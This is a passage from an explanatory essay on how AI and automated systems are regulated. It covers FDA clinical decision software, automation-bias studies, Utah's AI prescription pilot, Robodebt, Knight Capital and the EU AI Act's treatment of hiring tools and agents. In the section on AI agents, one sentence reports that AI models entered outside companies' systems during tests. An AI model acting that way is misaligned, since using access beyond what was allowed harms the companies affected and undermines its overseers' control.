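1. It does not analyse a medical image, or a signal or pattern from a diagnostic test or sensor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
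3. It supports or advises a health professional, as opposed to a patient.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for its advice independently, so that they do not rely mainly on the software.

These conditions combine directness, autonomy and severity, the three proposed bases for deciding how much scrutiny software needs. The third condition depends on directness, because software that advises patients remains a device. The fourth depends on autonomy. Severity matters through urgency, since the FDA considers a professional who must act at once to have too little time to review the reasoning behind a recommendation. A sepsis alarm is therefore a device, while a program that lists treatments for high cholesterol need not be.

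The FDA revised this guidance in January 2026. The 2022 version treated software that gave one specific recommendation as a device. The agency keeps that reading of the law but will no longer enforce device requirements when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. For example, a program may recommend a particular antibiotic based on symptoms and recent hospital stays. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA does not explain how developers should decide whether only one option is appropriate. A clinician can accept a single answer with less thought than a list requires, so the change probably makes independent review more important.

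The weak point is how a developer shows that such review is possible. The FDA recommends a plain-language account of the method, the data and the validation studies, along with a note of any missing patient information. It says some developers may need usability tests, but doesn't ask for proof that clinicians catch the software's mistakes. The FDA also warns about automation bias, which can lead clinicians to follow bad advice or miss a problem because no alert appeared.

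### Do clinicians catch the errors?

Experiments suggest that clinicians often miss errors. In a 2023 study in *Radiology*, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms with suggestions that the researchers said came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Accuracy when the suggestion was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
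|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group gave the correct grade less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The harm is probably smaller in ordinary practice, because nearly a third of the later suggestions in the experiment were wrong and no real patient was at risk. Still, the experiment shows that a qualified reader can fail to correct a wrong suggestion even with the image in front of them.

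A larger experiment, published by Jabbour and colleagues in *JAMA* in 2023, tested whether explanations help. It gave 457 US clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and asked for the cause. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. Predictions from a standard model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, while predictions from a deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 points. One biased model was more likely to predict pneumonia if the patient was 80 or older.

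Some clinicians also saw a heat map of the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the model, which could have revealed the bias. Their accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, which was not significantly different from the fall without heat maps. This undermines the idea that a person who can see the basis for a recommendation will catch its faults. However, a heat map is a poor explanation compared with the guidelines and studies that the FDA wants developers to cite, and the exemption doesn't cover software that reads X-rays. A fairer test would plant errors in exempt software and count how many its users catch.

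The two effects also give a rough estimate of when such a tool stops being useful. If a model behaves like the biased one for a share *b* of patients and like the standard one for the rest, its average effect on accuracy is 2.9 × (1 − *b*) − 11.3 × *b* percentage points, which reaches zero when *b* is about 0.20. By these figures, a tool that was badly biased for more than about a fifth of patients would make clinicians less accurate overall, even though it helped with the rest.

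The Swedish mammography trial gives a much more favourable picture of people working with AI. Gommers and colleagues published its full results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to AI-supported screening, in which software scored each mammogram for risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read the mammograms with lower scores, and two read those with the highest.

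Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and caused no more false alarms. Cancers found between screenings were 12% less common with AI, though that difference was not statistically significant. In earlier results from the trial, AI cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

These results are compatible with automation bias. Radiologists in the AI group may well have followed some wrong scores, but the trial measured the net effect, and the software's help outweighed any such errors. Dratsch and colleagues measured how radiologists perform when the software is wrong. That performance might be even worse with a more reliable system, because people tend to check less when they seldom see it fail. A regulator needs both measurements, because a tool can improve average performance while making users less likely to catch its mistakes.

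The trial also complicates the link between autonomy and risk. The software decided how many people would look at each mammogram, and detection rose even though most women had one reader instead of two. A radiologist still read every image, though, so the trial does not show that software could safely clear women on its own. It also tested only one AI system in one country's screening programme, so other hospitals might not get the same results.

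### Prescriptions without a doctor

Utah went beyond assisted reading in 2026, when it became the first US state to let an AI system renew prescriptions without a doctor, according to Constantin (2026), in *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board*. Patients talk to a chatbot, made by the company Doctronic, that decides whether to renew. State and federal laws do not technically allow this, but Utah waived its requirements and the FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene (Associated Press, *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?*, 2026).

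The state limited what the system could do when it announced the pilot in January. The system can renew about 190 common medicines that a clinician has already prescribed, but it cannot start a new treatment. It also cannot renew painkillers, drugs for attention deficit disorder or injections. It must pass uncertain cases to a doctor, and doctors check the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine. Doctronic also took out malpractice insurance for the system.

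Checking 250 renewals is useful but cannot rule out rare errors. If doctors find no mistakes in 250 independent renewals, the zero-failure formula from the section on cars gives 95% confidence only that the error rate is below about 3 ÷ 250, or 1.2%. At a 1% error rate, 1,000 of 100,000 renewals would be wrong. Most of those errors might be harmless, but a few could involve a drug that has become dangerous because the patient has failing kidneys or has started another medicine.

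Doctronic told the state that its treatment plans had matched doctors' in 99.2% of 500 urgent care cases. That is encouraging, but planning urgent care is a different task from deciding whether a long-term medicine is still safe. IDx-DR had to pass a trial on its intended patients, in the clinics where it would be used. On the IMDRF grid, renewing a medicine for a serious condition would count as treatment, and the system would move up to Category IV if a patient used it without professional support. By that standard, the pilot began with too little evidence, even if most renewals are routine.

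Utah's medical board wants the state to halt the pilot. A middle course would be to have doctors keep checking a random sample after the first 250 and to track hospital admissions among patients whose prescriptions the system renewed. Patients who run out of medicine because they cannot get an appointment are also harmed, so any comparison should include them.

The FDA is considering how to handle such systems nationally, and in August 2026 it published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI (FDA, 2026). The paper asks for views on risk assessment, evaluation before sale and monitoring afterwards. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) describes a framework with two axes: how independently a device acts and how consequential a wrong output would be. This framework resembles the IMDRF grid but makes autonomy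 an explicit axis.

The paper drew hundreds of comments, according to *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026). The Chamber, a business lobby, supports the two axes but wants the FDA to refine them. The AMA, the largest association of US doctors, has called for risk-based oversight. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that groups representing healthcare providers want developers to be responsible for safety and performance, because developers are best placed to evaluate their own products. The automation bias experiments partly support this position, since it would be harsh to blame a doctor for missing an error that most doctors miss.

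Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some lawyers question the FDA's authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties. US states license doctors and the FDA regulates devices, so it is unclear who should approve a device that practises medicine.

### Health advice from general chatbots

The main objection to rules based on intended use is that people get medical advice from products whose makers claim no medical purpose. OpenAI said in January 2026 that more than 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health and wellness, but it also says ChatGPT is not intended for diagnosis or treatment. A small company that sells a symptom checker may therefore have to follow medical device rules that don't apply to a general chatbot answering the same question for far more people.

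A medical model's accuracy when tested alone is a poor guide to whether people who use it will get the right help. In a randomised study published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026, Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical problems and asked what the condition might be and where to seek help. On their own, the AI models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People who used the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than a control group that used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine. Some users left out important details, and others did not act on good suggestions. The study used older models, including GPT-4o, so newer ones may do better.

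Regulators have only partly answered the objection. Under the FDA's guidance, software that makes recommendations to patients meets the definition of a device, but Covington notes that the January revision announced no new policy for health chatbots or symptom checkers. The agency planned to update a separate policy on mobile medical apps, and that update might clarify the boundary. States have relied on their companion chatbot laws and on lawsuits against OpenAI, though lawsuits can punish harm but don't require anyone to test the advice first.

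Applying medical device rules to every general chatbot would be excessive, since most conversations aren't about medicine and many health questions are trivial. It might be better for a health regulator to require an assessment once enough people rely on a chatbot for medical advice, an idea it could borrow from China's user thresholds for companion services. The company would then have to run a study like Bean's on its current model, with ordinary people asking the questions.

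## Robodebt and Knight Capital: harm with little or no direct interaction

Robodebt was an Australian government scheme that automatically raised welfare debts from 2015 to 2019. Unlike people who ask a chatbot about their health, the people it affected did not choose to deal with it. Most investors affected by Knight Capital's trading software in 2012 had probably never heard of it. Neither system was AI in the modern sense. According to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*, a public inquiry found that Robodebt could only follow business rules. The two cases are still a good test of what a rule based on direct interaction would miss.

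### How Robodebt calculated debts

Australian welfare benefits depend on how much a person earns each fortnight. Recipients reported their earnings to the Department of Human Services, and their employers separately reported earnings to the tax office, usually as a total for the year. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes how Robodebt compared the two. The software divided the annual income evenly among the fortnights and checked each result against what the person had reported. If the averaged figure was higher, the department asked the person to explain. If the person could not explain or did not reply, the department demanded money back.

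Suppose someone earns $26,000 in the first half of the tax year, at $2,000 a fortnight. The person then loses the job, claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights and truthfully reports earning nothing. Averaging assigns $1,000 to each of the 26 fortnights, so the person seems to have hidden $1,000 a fortnight while on benefits. The size of the false debt depends on the benefit rules. A hypothetical benefit might pay $500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for each dollar earned above $100.

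| | What happened | What averaging assumed |
|---|---|---|
| First 13 fortnights | Earned $2,000 each, claimed nothing | Earned $1,000 each |
| Last 13 fortnights | Earned nothing, received $500 each | Earned $1,000 each, so was due only $50 |
| Overpayment | None | 13 × $450 = $5,850 |

Robodebt also added a 10% penalty, which would bring the demand to $6,435.

The annual income in this example is correct, and averaging would not harm someone who earned the same amount every fortnight. It would also have worked here if the employer had given the exact dates of the job, but employers only had to name the tax year. People who need benefits for part of a year are especially unlikely to have steady earnings. An expert witness to the inquiry makes this point in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* about students, whose academic year does not coincide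 with Australia's tax year.

### The checks that the department removed

The department had compared its records with the tax office's for years, but it had used a mismatch only as a reason to investigate. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), which reprints much of the inquiry's overview, describes the older process. Officers reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year. They read each file, contacted the recipient and, if that did not settle it, required employers to provide details of each payment. They used averaging only in limited circumstances, often with the recipient's agreement.

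Under Robodebt, recipients had to disprove the debt themselves. The department left its compliance division's telephone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online. It asked about earnings from up to five years earlier, although its own website had told people to keep payslips for only six months.

The expected savings depended on removing the officers. The scheme began with 866,857 possible overpayments from three tax years. At the old rate, officers would have needed about 43 years to review them all. From September 2016 the department sent 20,000 letters a week, enough to cover that number in about 43 weeks.

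In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of people made contact. Some letters went to old addresses, and the software averaged people's income if they didn't reply. By late January 2017, 99,404 people, or 76% of those who had gone through the online system, had debts based on averaging. Some people who did reply confirmed their income for the period, as the letter asked, without any warning that the software would then spread it over the whole year.

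In total, the government unlawfully claimed at least $1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, or roughly $4,100 each, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021). It recovered about $751 million from 381,000 of them. (All Robodebt sums are in Australian dollars.)

### What a test of the letters and form would have found

People dealt with Robodebt through a letter and an online form, so a regulator concerned with direct interaction would have examined those and found faults. The department had not tested the screens on users before the full launch, people struggled to upload documents, and the system sometimes deleted income they had already declared. A clearer letter would have helped many people defend themselves.

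But a perfect form would still have passed its answers to the same faulty calculation, and people who never received the letter would not have seen the form. To find the main error, a tester had to compare averaged earnings with actual earnings. Officers had already established the facts in thousands of older cases, so the department could easily have run the averaging on a few hundred of them and counted the false debts. This test would probably have understated the rate of false debts, because officers had picked the files where an overpayment was most likely, but it should still have revealed the problem.

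Even a good test might not have stopped the scheme, because officials already had serious warnings. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The proposal that went to Cabinet a few months later did not mention averaging and said that no new legislation was necessary. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, concluded in April 2017 that the system was operating lawfully. The National Anti-Corruption Commission has since cleared four people but found that two officials engaged in serious corrupt conduct, one by misleading colleagues who were preparing the Cabinet submission and the other by misleading the Ombudsman.

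Tribunals also rejected averaging in many individual cases. The government did not stop until November 2019, after the Solicitor-General advised that parts of the process broke social security law. Robodebt was therefore a failure of governance even more than of testing.

### The Royal Commission and the settlements

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It found that removing the human element was a key factor in the harm, as IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* notes. Two of the commission's 57 recommendations deal directly with automated decisions. The first is for a consistent legal framework that would give people affected by a decision a clear way to seek review and let outside experts examine the algorithms. The second is for a body to monitor and audit such systems for fairness, bias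 and ease of use. Both would apply whether or not a system converses with anyone.

In *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, the legal scholar Terry Carney argues that the reforms since then protect individual rights better and have promising but untested potential against systemic harm, but do little about the deeper structural causes.

The government promised to cancel the unlawful debts and refund what it had collected. In 2021 it settled a class action for $112 million. The Royal Commission then uncovered new evidence, and the claimants' lawyers appealed against the settlement in 2024. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another $475 million. Attorney-General Michelle Rowland said in *Robodebt Class Action Appeal Settlement* that this would be the largest class action settlement in Australian history.

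The Federal Court approved the settlement on June 23, 2026. About 125,000 people had registered, so the average is about $3,800 each before deductions. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the scheme's total cost to the government at more than $2.4 billion. The package of measures that included Robodebt was supposed to save $1.7 billion over five years. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, claimants who choose a fixed payment should receive it by March 2027, and individually assessed payments should start in mid-2028.

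### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was a US broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Its order router took a customer's order, called a parent order, and split it into smaller child orders to send to exchanges. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, traces the failure back nine years:

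1. In 2003, Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg but left its code on the router's servers.
2. In 2005, Knight moved the counter that told Power Peg when a parent order was complete. It did not test whether Power Peg still worked.
3. In 2012, Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme. The new code reused the flag that had once switched on Power Peg.
4. In late July, a technician copied the new code to seven of the router's eight servers and missed the last one. Nobody checked.
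5. On August 1, orders with the flag reached the eighth server and switched on Power Peg. Without its counter, it kept sending child orders for parent orders that were already complete.

The router turned 212 customer orders into about 4 million trades in 154 stocks in 45 minutes, or nearly 1,500 trades a second. Knight lost over $460 million, which is only about $115 per trade. In the earlier expected-harm formula, the damage therefore came mainly from the number of uncaught errors.

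Knight's staff had several chances to notice the problem. Before the market opened, an internal system sent them 97 emails that mentioned an error with Power Peg, but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and staff generally did not read them. When trading began, senior staff saw a large position building up, but their monitoring tool did not display the limits or raise an alarm, and it lagged when volumes were high.

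Engineers then tried to fix the router while it was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, and orders reaching those servers began to trigger Power Peg too. People were watching and could intervene, but their intervention made the problem worse.

### Controls on trading software

The US already had a rule for this kind of failure. Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, requires brokers to have controls that block orders before they reach the market if they exceed pre-set credit or capital limits or appear to be mistakes or duplicates. Brokers must review these controls at least once a year, and the chief executive must certify them. Because the rule applies to market access, it covers orders from people as well as from software. Knight paid $12 million to settle the SEC's charges in the first enforcement action under the rule (SEC (2013)).

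The EU's trigger is closer to autonomy. Its financial markets law defines algorithmic trading as trading in which a computer sets details of an order, such as its timing, price or size, with limited or no human intervention. The definition does not depend on how the algorithm works, so it covers software that uses machine learning. Detailed requirements, known as RTS 6, have applied since 2018. Firms must test an algorithm before they deploy or substantially update it, keep the test environment separate from live trading, and release the algorithm within set limits. They must also have a kill function that can immediately cancel all their unexecuted orders, and assess their own systems every year.

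The table compares some of these controls with what Knight had.

| Control | Where it is required | What Knight had |
|---|---|---|
| Capital limits that block orders | Rule 15c3-5 | A $2 million limit on the account collecting the trades, with no link to order entry |
| Price limits | Both | A limit that did not cover these 212 orders |
| Blocks on duplicate orders | Rule 15c3-5 | No comparison of orders leaving the router with those entering it |
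| Tests of new or changed software | RTS 6 | No retest of Power Peg after the 2005 change |
| Kill function | RTS 6 | No procedure for halting the router when it misbehaved |
| Annual review | Both | Reviews that did not consider a fault in the router |

The SEC says a second person checking the installation could have averted the loss. More testing of the new code would not have prevented it, because that code worked. A hard limit on positions would have been more dependable, since it does not require anyone to foresee the specific fault. Knight ended up with about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions. If they grew at a steady rate, they would have passed $2 million in about a second, before anyone could have reacted.

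The department could similarly have limited the damage from Robodebt by capping the number of new debts until officers had checked a random sample against employers' records. Instead, it moved from a trial with about 1,000 recipients to 20,000 letters a week without properly evaluating its pilots.

### Dealing with a system and being affected by it

In both the Robodebt and Knight Capital cases, some of the people harmed never dealt with the system, although many of the people a system affects do, by talking to it, touching it or filling in its forms.

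| Person | Dealt with the system? | Subject to its decision? | Affected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient who used Robodebt's online form | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Former recipient whose letter went to an old address | No | Yes | Yes |
| Relative of someone who died after a Robodebt demand | No | No | Yes |
| Investor trading a stock that Knight's software distorted | No | No | Yes |

The bereaved relatives became part of the class action only in 2026. *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026), the judgment that approved the new settlement, refers to many documented deaths connected to Robodebt demands. The new settlement extended compensation to people who suffered a recognised psychiatric illness because of such a death. They had no right to a share of the original settlement.

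Investors had even less direct interaction with Knight's router. In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of the trading and the price moved by more than 10%. Some investors got a worse price than they otherwise would have, and others got a better one. A regulator could have asked all of Knight's customers about its service without learning anything about this risk.

Supporters of the interaction view could reply that this reading of "interaction" is too narrow. Robodebt put nobody between the software and the recipient, and a demand for money is more serious contact than a chat. On this view, anyone subject to a system's decision interacts with it, even if the debt letter never reaches them. This is the best reply available, and it brings Robodebt within the rule. It also fits the sound legal principle that people should be able to learn why the state has made a decision about them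 and to challenge it.

However, the wider definition also covers a library system that issues a 50-cent fine. To decide that Robodebt needs more testing than the library system, a regulator has to consider how much money is at stake and how easily people can recover from a mistake. The regulator is then applying a rule about impact, as the EU AI Act does when it treats decisions about welfare benefits as high-risk. The EU's data protection law also restricts decisions that a computer makes alone, but only if they have legal or similarly significant effects. The wider definition still leaves out the bereaved relatives and the investors. Extending it to them would make "interaction" mean the same as "being affected", so the rule would no longer depend on directness.

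A strict interaction rule could also encourage designers to remove human contact, because systems that talk to people would face the most testing. An agency could reduce its obligations by sending bills without talking to people first. Robodebt became more dangerous when the department cut people's contact with its officers, because those conversations had been a way to discover mistakes.

### How much autonomy explains

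Both systems were highly autonomous but unsophisticated, and both acted much faster than the people they replaced. A regulator looking for advanced AI would have overlooked both.

Autonomy explains Knight's loss better than it explains Robodebt. Knight's staff had 45 minutes to intervene and did not understand what was happening. The Australian government had almost three years after newspapers began reporting false debts in December 2016, but more time helps little if the people in charge do not want to stop. Most of the 433,000 people probably received their demands during those years.

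The department also ran a manual version of Robodebt in 2015, in which officers handled the cases but still used the tax office's figures to raise a debt when nobody replied. Putting a person back into the process would therefore not have been enough unless that person was also allowed to ring the employer and drop the debt.

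## The EU AI Act: rules that follow use and industry

Putting a person back into the process also does little to reduce a company's obligations under the EU AI Act. The Act's most demanding rules apply to AI systems with certain uses, even if a person approves everything the system produces.

Suppose a company sells employers a tool that compares job applications with the job description and gives the recruiter a ranked list. The Act classifies this tool as high-risk because a low ranking can keep someone from getting a job. A regulator who judged risk by autonomy or direct interaction would place it among the lowest-risk systems. The tool only produces the list, the recruiter chooses whom to interview and may ignore the ranking, and applicants never interact with the tool.

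### How the Act classifies the ranking tool

| Category | What brings a system into it | Example from hiring | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | A practice that the Act bans | Software that reads employees' emotions from their faces | Nobody may sell or use it, with narrow exceptions |
| High-risk | A safety role in certain products (Annex I) or a listed use (Annex III) | The ranking tool | Testing, documentation and an assessment before sale |
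| Disclosure duties | Direct interaction with people, or generating content | A chatbot that answers applicants' questions | The provider must make clear that it is AI |
| Everything else | None of these | A spam filter for the recruiter's inbox | Hardly any duties |

A system can be in more than one category. A chatbot that interviews applicants and scores their answers is high-risk and also has to disclose that it is AI. A tool that judged applicants' enthusiasm from videos of their faces would probably be illegal, since the Act bans emotion recognition in workplaces except for medical or safety reasons.

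An AI system can be high-risk under either of two annexes to the Act. Annex I lists EU product safety laws, such as the one on medical devices. A system is high-risk under Annex I if it is a product covered by one of those laws, or a safety component of such a product, and the law requires an outside assessment of the product. Annex III lists 25 uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. The ranking tool is high-risk under Annex III because the employment entry covers systems that filter job applications or evaluate candidates.

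The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) include an example of almost the same tool, which produces a "top 5 candidates" list that recruiters are free to override. The Commission still classes it as high-risk because the rankings are a primary input to the decision. It adds that hiring controls access to a livelihood, and that employers have much more power and information than applicants. The guidelines are not binding. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded reports in *Draft High-Risk Guidelines* (2026) that the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026.

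Article 6(3) lets a company exempt a system with a listed use if the system meets any one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as converting CVs to a standard format.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing people's assessments unless someone properly reviews them.
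- It prepares material for an assessment, for example by indexing files.

The ranking tool meets none of these conditions. The Commission does not regard scoring or ranking as a narrow procedural task, and it says a system that makes a specific recommendation about a case does more than prepare for a decision. The tool also profiles applicants, meaning that it uses personal data to evaluate them, and the Act never exempts a system with a listed use if it profiles people. By contrast, the Commission would exempt software that schedules interviews or checks whether an applicant belongs to the bar association.

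The company itself decides whether its system qualifies for the exemption. It must document its reasoning and register the system in an EU database, and authorities can overrule its decision. They can also fine the company if they find that it misclassified the system to avoid the rules.

### Who tests the tool

Article 9 requires the company to test its own tool before sale, against measures and thresholds that it has set in advance and that suit the tool's purpose. Other articles require the company to examine its data for bias, keep technical documentation, and design the tool so that it logs events automatically, people can oversee it, and it is appropriately accurate.

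The Act doesn't set a pass mark. If the tool shortlists 12% of men and 9% of women, the company has to work out whether differences in qualifications explain the gap and decide how large a gap is acceptable. Official technical standards are meant to supply more detail, and a company that follows them is presumed to comply. The European Union cited delays to these standards as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules.

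The company then carries out a conformity assessment to show that the tool meets the Act's requirements. For employment tools, Article 43 prescribes internal control, in which the company checks its own quality management system and technical documentation without an outside body. Among the uses in Annex III, only biometric systems can currently need an outside assessor. A tool that screens thousands of applicants therefore does not need the outside assessment that the Machinery Regulation requires for a garage lift.

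This seems too light. If hundreds of employers buy the same tool, an applicant it wrongly ranks low may be rejected repeatedly for the same reason, and no single employer would notice. An independent audit every two years, like the one California will require for children's chatbots, could look for such patterns across employers.

After selling the tool, the company must monitor how it performs and report serious incidents, including deaths, injuries and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*, a reference page on the law, lists the maximum fine for most violations as €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

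The employer must assign competent people to oversee the tool and tell applicants that it uses one. A rejected applicant can ask for an explanation of the tool's role. A private employer would not usually have to assess the tool's effect on fundamental rights before using it. *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, a scholarly introduction to the Act, says this duty falls on public authorities and on those who use AI to judge creditworthiness or price insurance.

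### What applies in December 2026

None of the high-risk duties applies to the ranking tool yet. The Digital Omnibus, which took effect in July 2026, postponed them by 16 months for the uses in Annex III and by a year for the products in Annex I.

| Start date | Rules |
|---|---|
| February 2, 2025 | Most of the prohibitions |
| August 2, 2025 | Duties for makers of general-purpose AI models, the models behind products such as ChatGPT |
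| August 2, 2026 | Disclosure duties; fines for makers of general-purpose models |
| December 2, 2026 | Ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material; marking of AI-generated content by systems already on sale before August 2026 |
| December 2, 2027 | High-risk duties for the uses in Annex III |
| August 2, 2028 | High-risk duties for the products in Annex I |

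The dates for general-purpose models come from Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. The law firm Cobalt stresses in *Digital Omnibus on AI* that the postponement did not change the August 2026 disclosure date.

If the company sells its first copy of the ranking tool before December 2, 2027, it can keep selling the same design without meeting the high-risk requirements, unless it makes a significant change. Tools intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, whether or not they change. Companies update this kind of software often, so the rule's effect will depend heavily on which changes count as significant. The rule also gives companies a reason to leave an old design alone when they should be improving it.

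The delay also means nobody can yet say whether the systems on the high-risk list do more harm than those left off it, or whether the required tests detect the harm.

### Where autonomy appears in the Act

The Act's definition of an AI system mentions autonomy. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows that Article 3 still covers machine-based systems "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy". A system must also infer from its inputs how to generate outputs, and this requirement limits the Act's reach more than the autonomy wording does. For example, Annex III covers AI that decides whether to reclaim public benefits, but Robodebt, despite its autonomy, would probably not have counted as AI because it only followed fixed rules.

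The exemption in Article 6(3) is close to a test of autonomy, because it depends on how much of the judgement the system contributes. The Commission would exempt software that writes a job description from qualifications a recruiter has chosen, but software that chooses the qualifications itself is high-risk. However, the Commission says that a company cannot escape the high-risk category just by requiring human involvement. The FDA is more willing to rely on clinicians to check software's advice, but the automation bias experiment with radiologists supports the Commission's position. A recruiter with 500 applications and a ready-made top five is unlikely to catch more errors than the radiologists did.

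Article 14(3) is the clearest case of a duty that increases with autonomy. It requires human oversight of a high-risk system to be commensurate with the system's risks, its level of autonomy and the context in which people use it. Suppose a second version of the ranking tool sends rejection emails itself. It remains in the same category and goes through the same internal assessment, but it needs stronger oversight. For example, the company might build in a delay before each email goes out, and the employer might have someone read a random sample of the rejected applications. So within the high-risk category, autonomy mainly affects governance. It affects testing less directly, through the added risks that the company has to test for.

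Autonomy can also influence which uses are on the list. Under Article 7, the Commission must consider how autonomously a system acts and whether a person can override it when deciding whether to add a use to Annex III. But the new use must belong to one of the eight existing areas, so adding "autonomous agents" as a separate category would require new legislation.

Finally, autonomy can affect how the Act treats general-purpose models. The Act places extra duties on models with systemic risk, meaning those powerful or widespread enough to cause large-scale harm. It presumes that a model is capable enough to qualify if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The Commission can also designate a model using the criteria in Annex XIII, which include the model's level of autonomy, the tools it can access, the size of its training data and the number of its users. The company that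 makes such a model must evaluate it, including with adversarial tests that try to make it misbehave.

This is the one place where greater autonomy can directly trigger a testing requirement. But autonomy is one criterion among many, and it is assessed for the model, not the product built on it. If two companies built a cautious assistant and an unsupervised agent on the same model, the Annex XIII assessment would be the same for both.

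### Where direct interaction appears

Direct interaction has a much smaller role. If a system interacts directly with people, Article 50(1) requires the company to design it so that they know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The aim is to prevent impersonation and deceit. The company does not have to find out how the conversations affect people.

In hiring, the rules are often lightest for systems that interact with applicants. The Commission would exempt software that emails applicants to confirm receipt of their applications. It also leaves out a tool that job seekers use to rank vacancies, since the job seeker controls it and the employer never sees the results. The rules are much stricter for a tool that an employer uses to rank applicants, although applicants never interact with it. This seems right, because a job seeker can ignore a bad suggestion, while an applicant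 whom the employer's tool ranks low may never find out.

The same approach works less well for companion chatbots. Companionship is not a listed use, so a chatbot that a lonely teenager talks to every night may have little more than a disclosure duty. The Act does ban AI that manipulates people or exploits their age or disability in ways likely to cause significant harm, which might cover the worst products. But it does not make a company study its users before release, as Ibrahim and colleagues recommend, or even do the risk assessment that Adam's Law requires.

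Emotion recognition is an odd exception. It is on the high-risk list, but only when the system infers emotions from biometric data, such as a person's face, voice or way of typing. A companion designed to detect sadness in a user's voice could therefore be high-risk, while one that detects it from the user's words would not be, even though it could encourage just as much dependence. The distinction makes sense as protection against intrusive surveillance, which is why biometrics are on the list, but it is a poor way to identify systems that could cause emotional harm.

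### Does the Act cover AI agents?

The Act has no separate category for AI agents. The Omnibus mentions "Agentic AI" only in a list of codes for the technologies an outside assessor is qualified to examine. The question of how the Act covers agents became more pressing in 2026, after AI models entered outside companies' systems during tests.

The Commission maintains that the existing rules are enough. Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, reports that a spokesperson said the EU already had "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards. The Commission's argument rests partly on the requirement that makers of models with systemic risk assess and reduce dangers, including loss of control. The rest comes from its draft guidelines, which explain how the high-risk list applies to products that can do many things.

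According to the European Commission, a general-purpose system is high-risk if the company describes it as broadly useful and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, because its intended purpose then includes those uses. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising suggests otherwise. The Commission would also assess an agent's linked actions as a whole, so a company could not avoid the rules by splitting a hiring decision into small steps that each look procedural.

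The objection is that the Act bases a system's category and tests on a purpose that its maker can state in advance. An agent that can do anything on a computer has no such purpose until someone gives it a task, and it may then choose steps that nobody requested.

A general office agent is a good test of both arguments. It reads email, edits documents and searches the web, but a manager at a small firm could also ask it to pick the best five of 200 applicants. During that task, it does the same job as the ranking tool.

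Under the Commission's reading, an agent that its vendor advertises for any office task is high-risk, and the vendor has the provider's duties. It is harder to decide what to test. The maker of the ranking tool can collect past applications and measure errors, but the office agent's vendor would also have to consider exam grading, credit checks and any other listed use that its advertising leaves open. Few vendors are likely to do all that for a product people buy mainly to deal with email, so most would presumably exclude the high-risk uses.

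Suppose the vendor does so clearly in all its materials, and the manager asks for a shortlist anyway. Under Article 25, anyone who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. The small firm might then have to test the agent and write its technical documentation before it could lawfully use the shortlist. It is unclear whether one request counts as changing the purpose, and the Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

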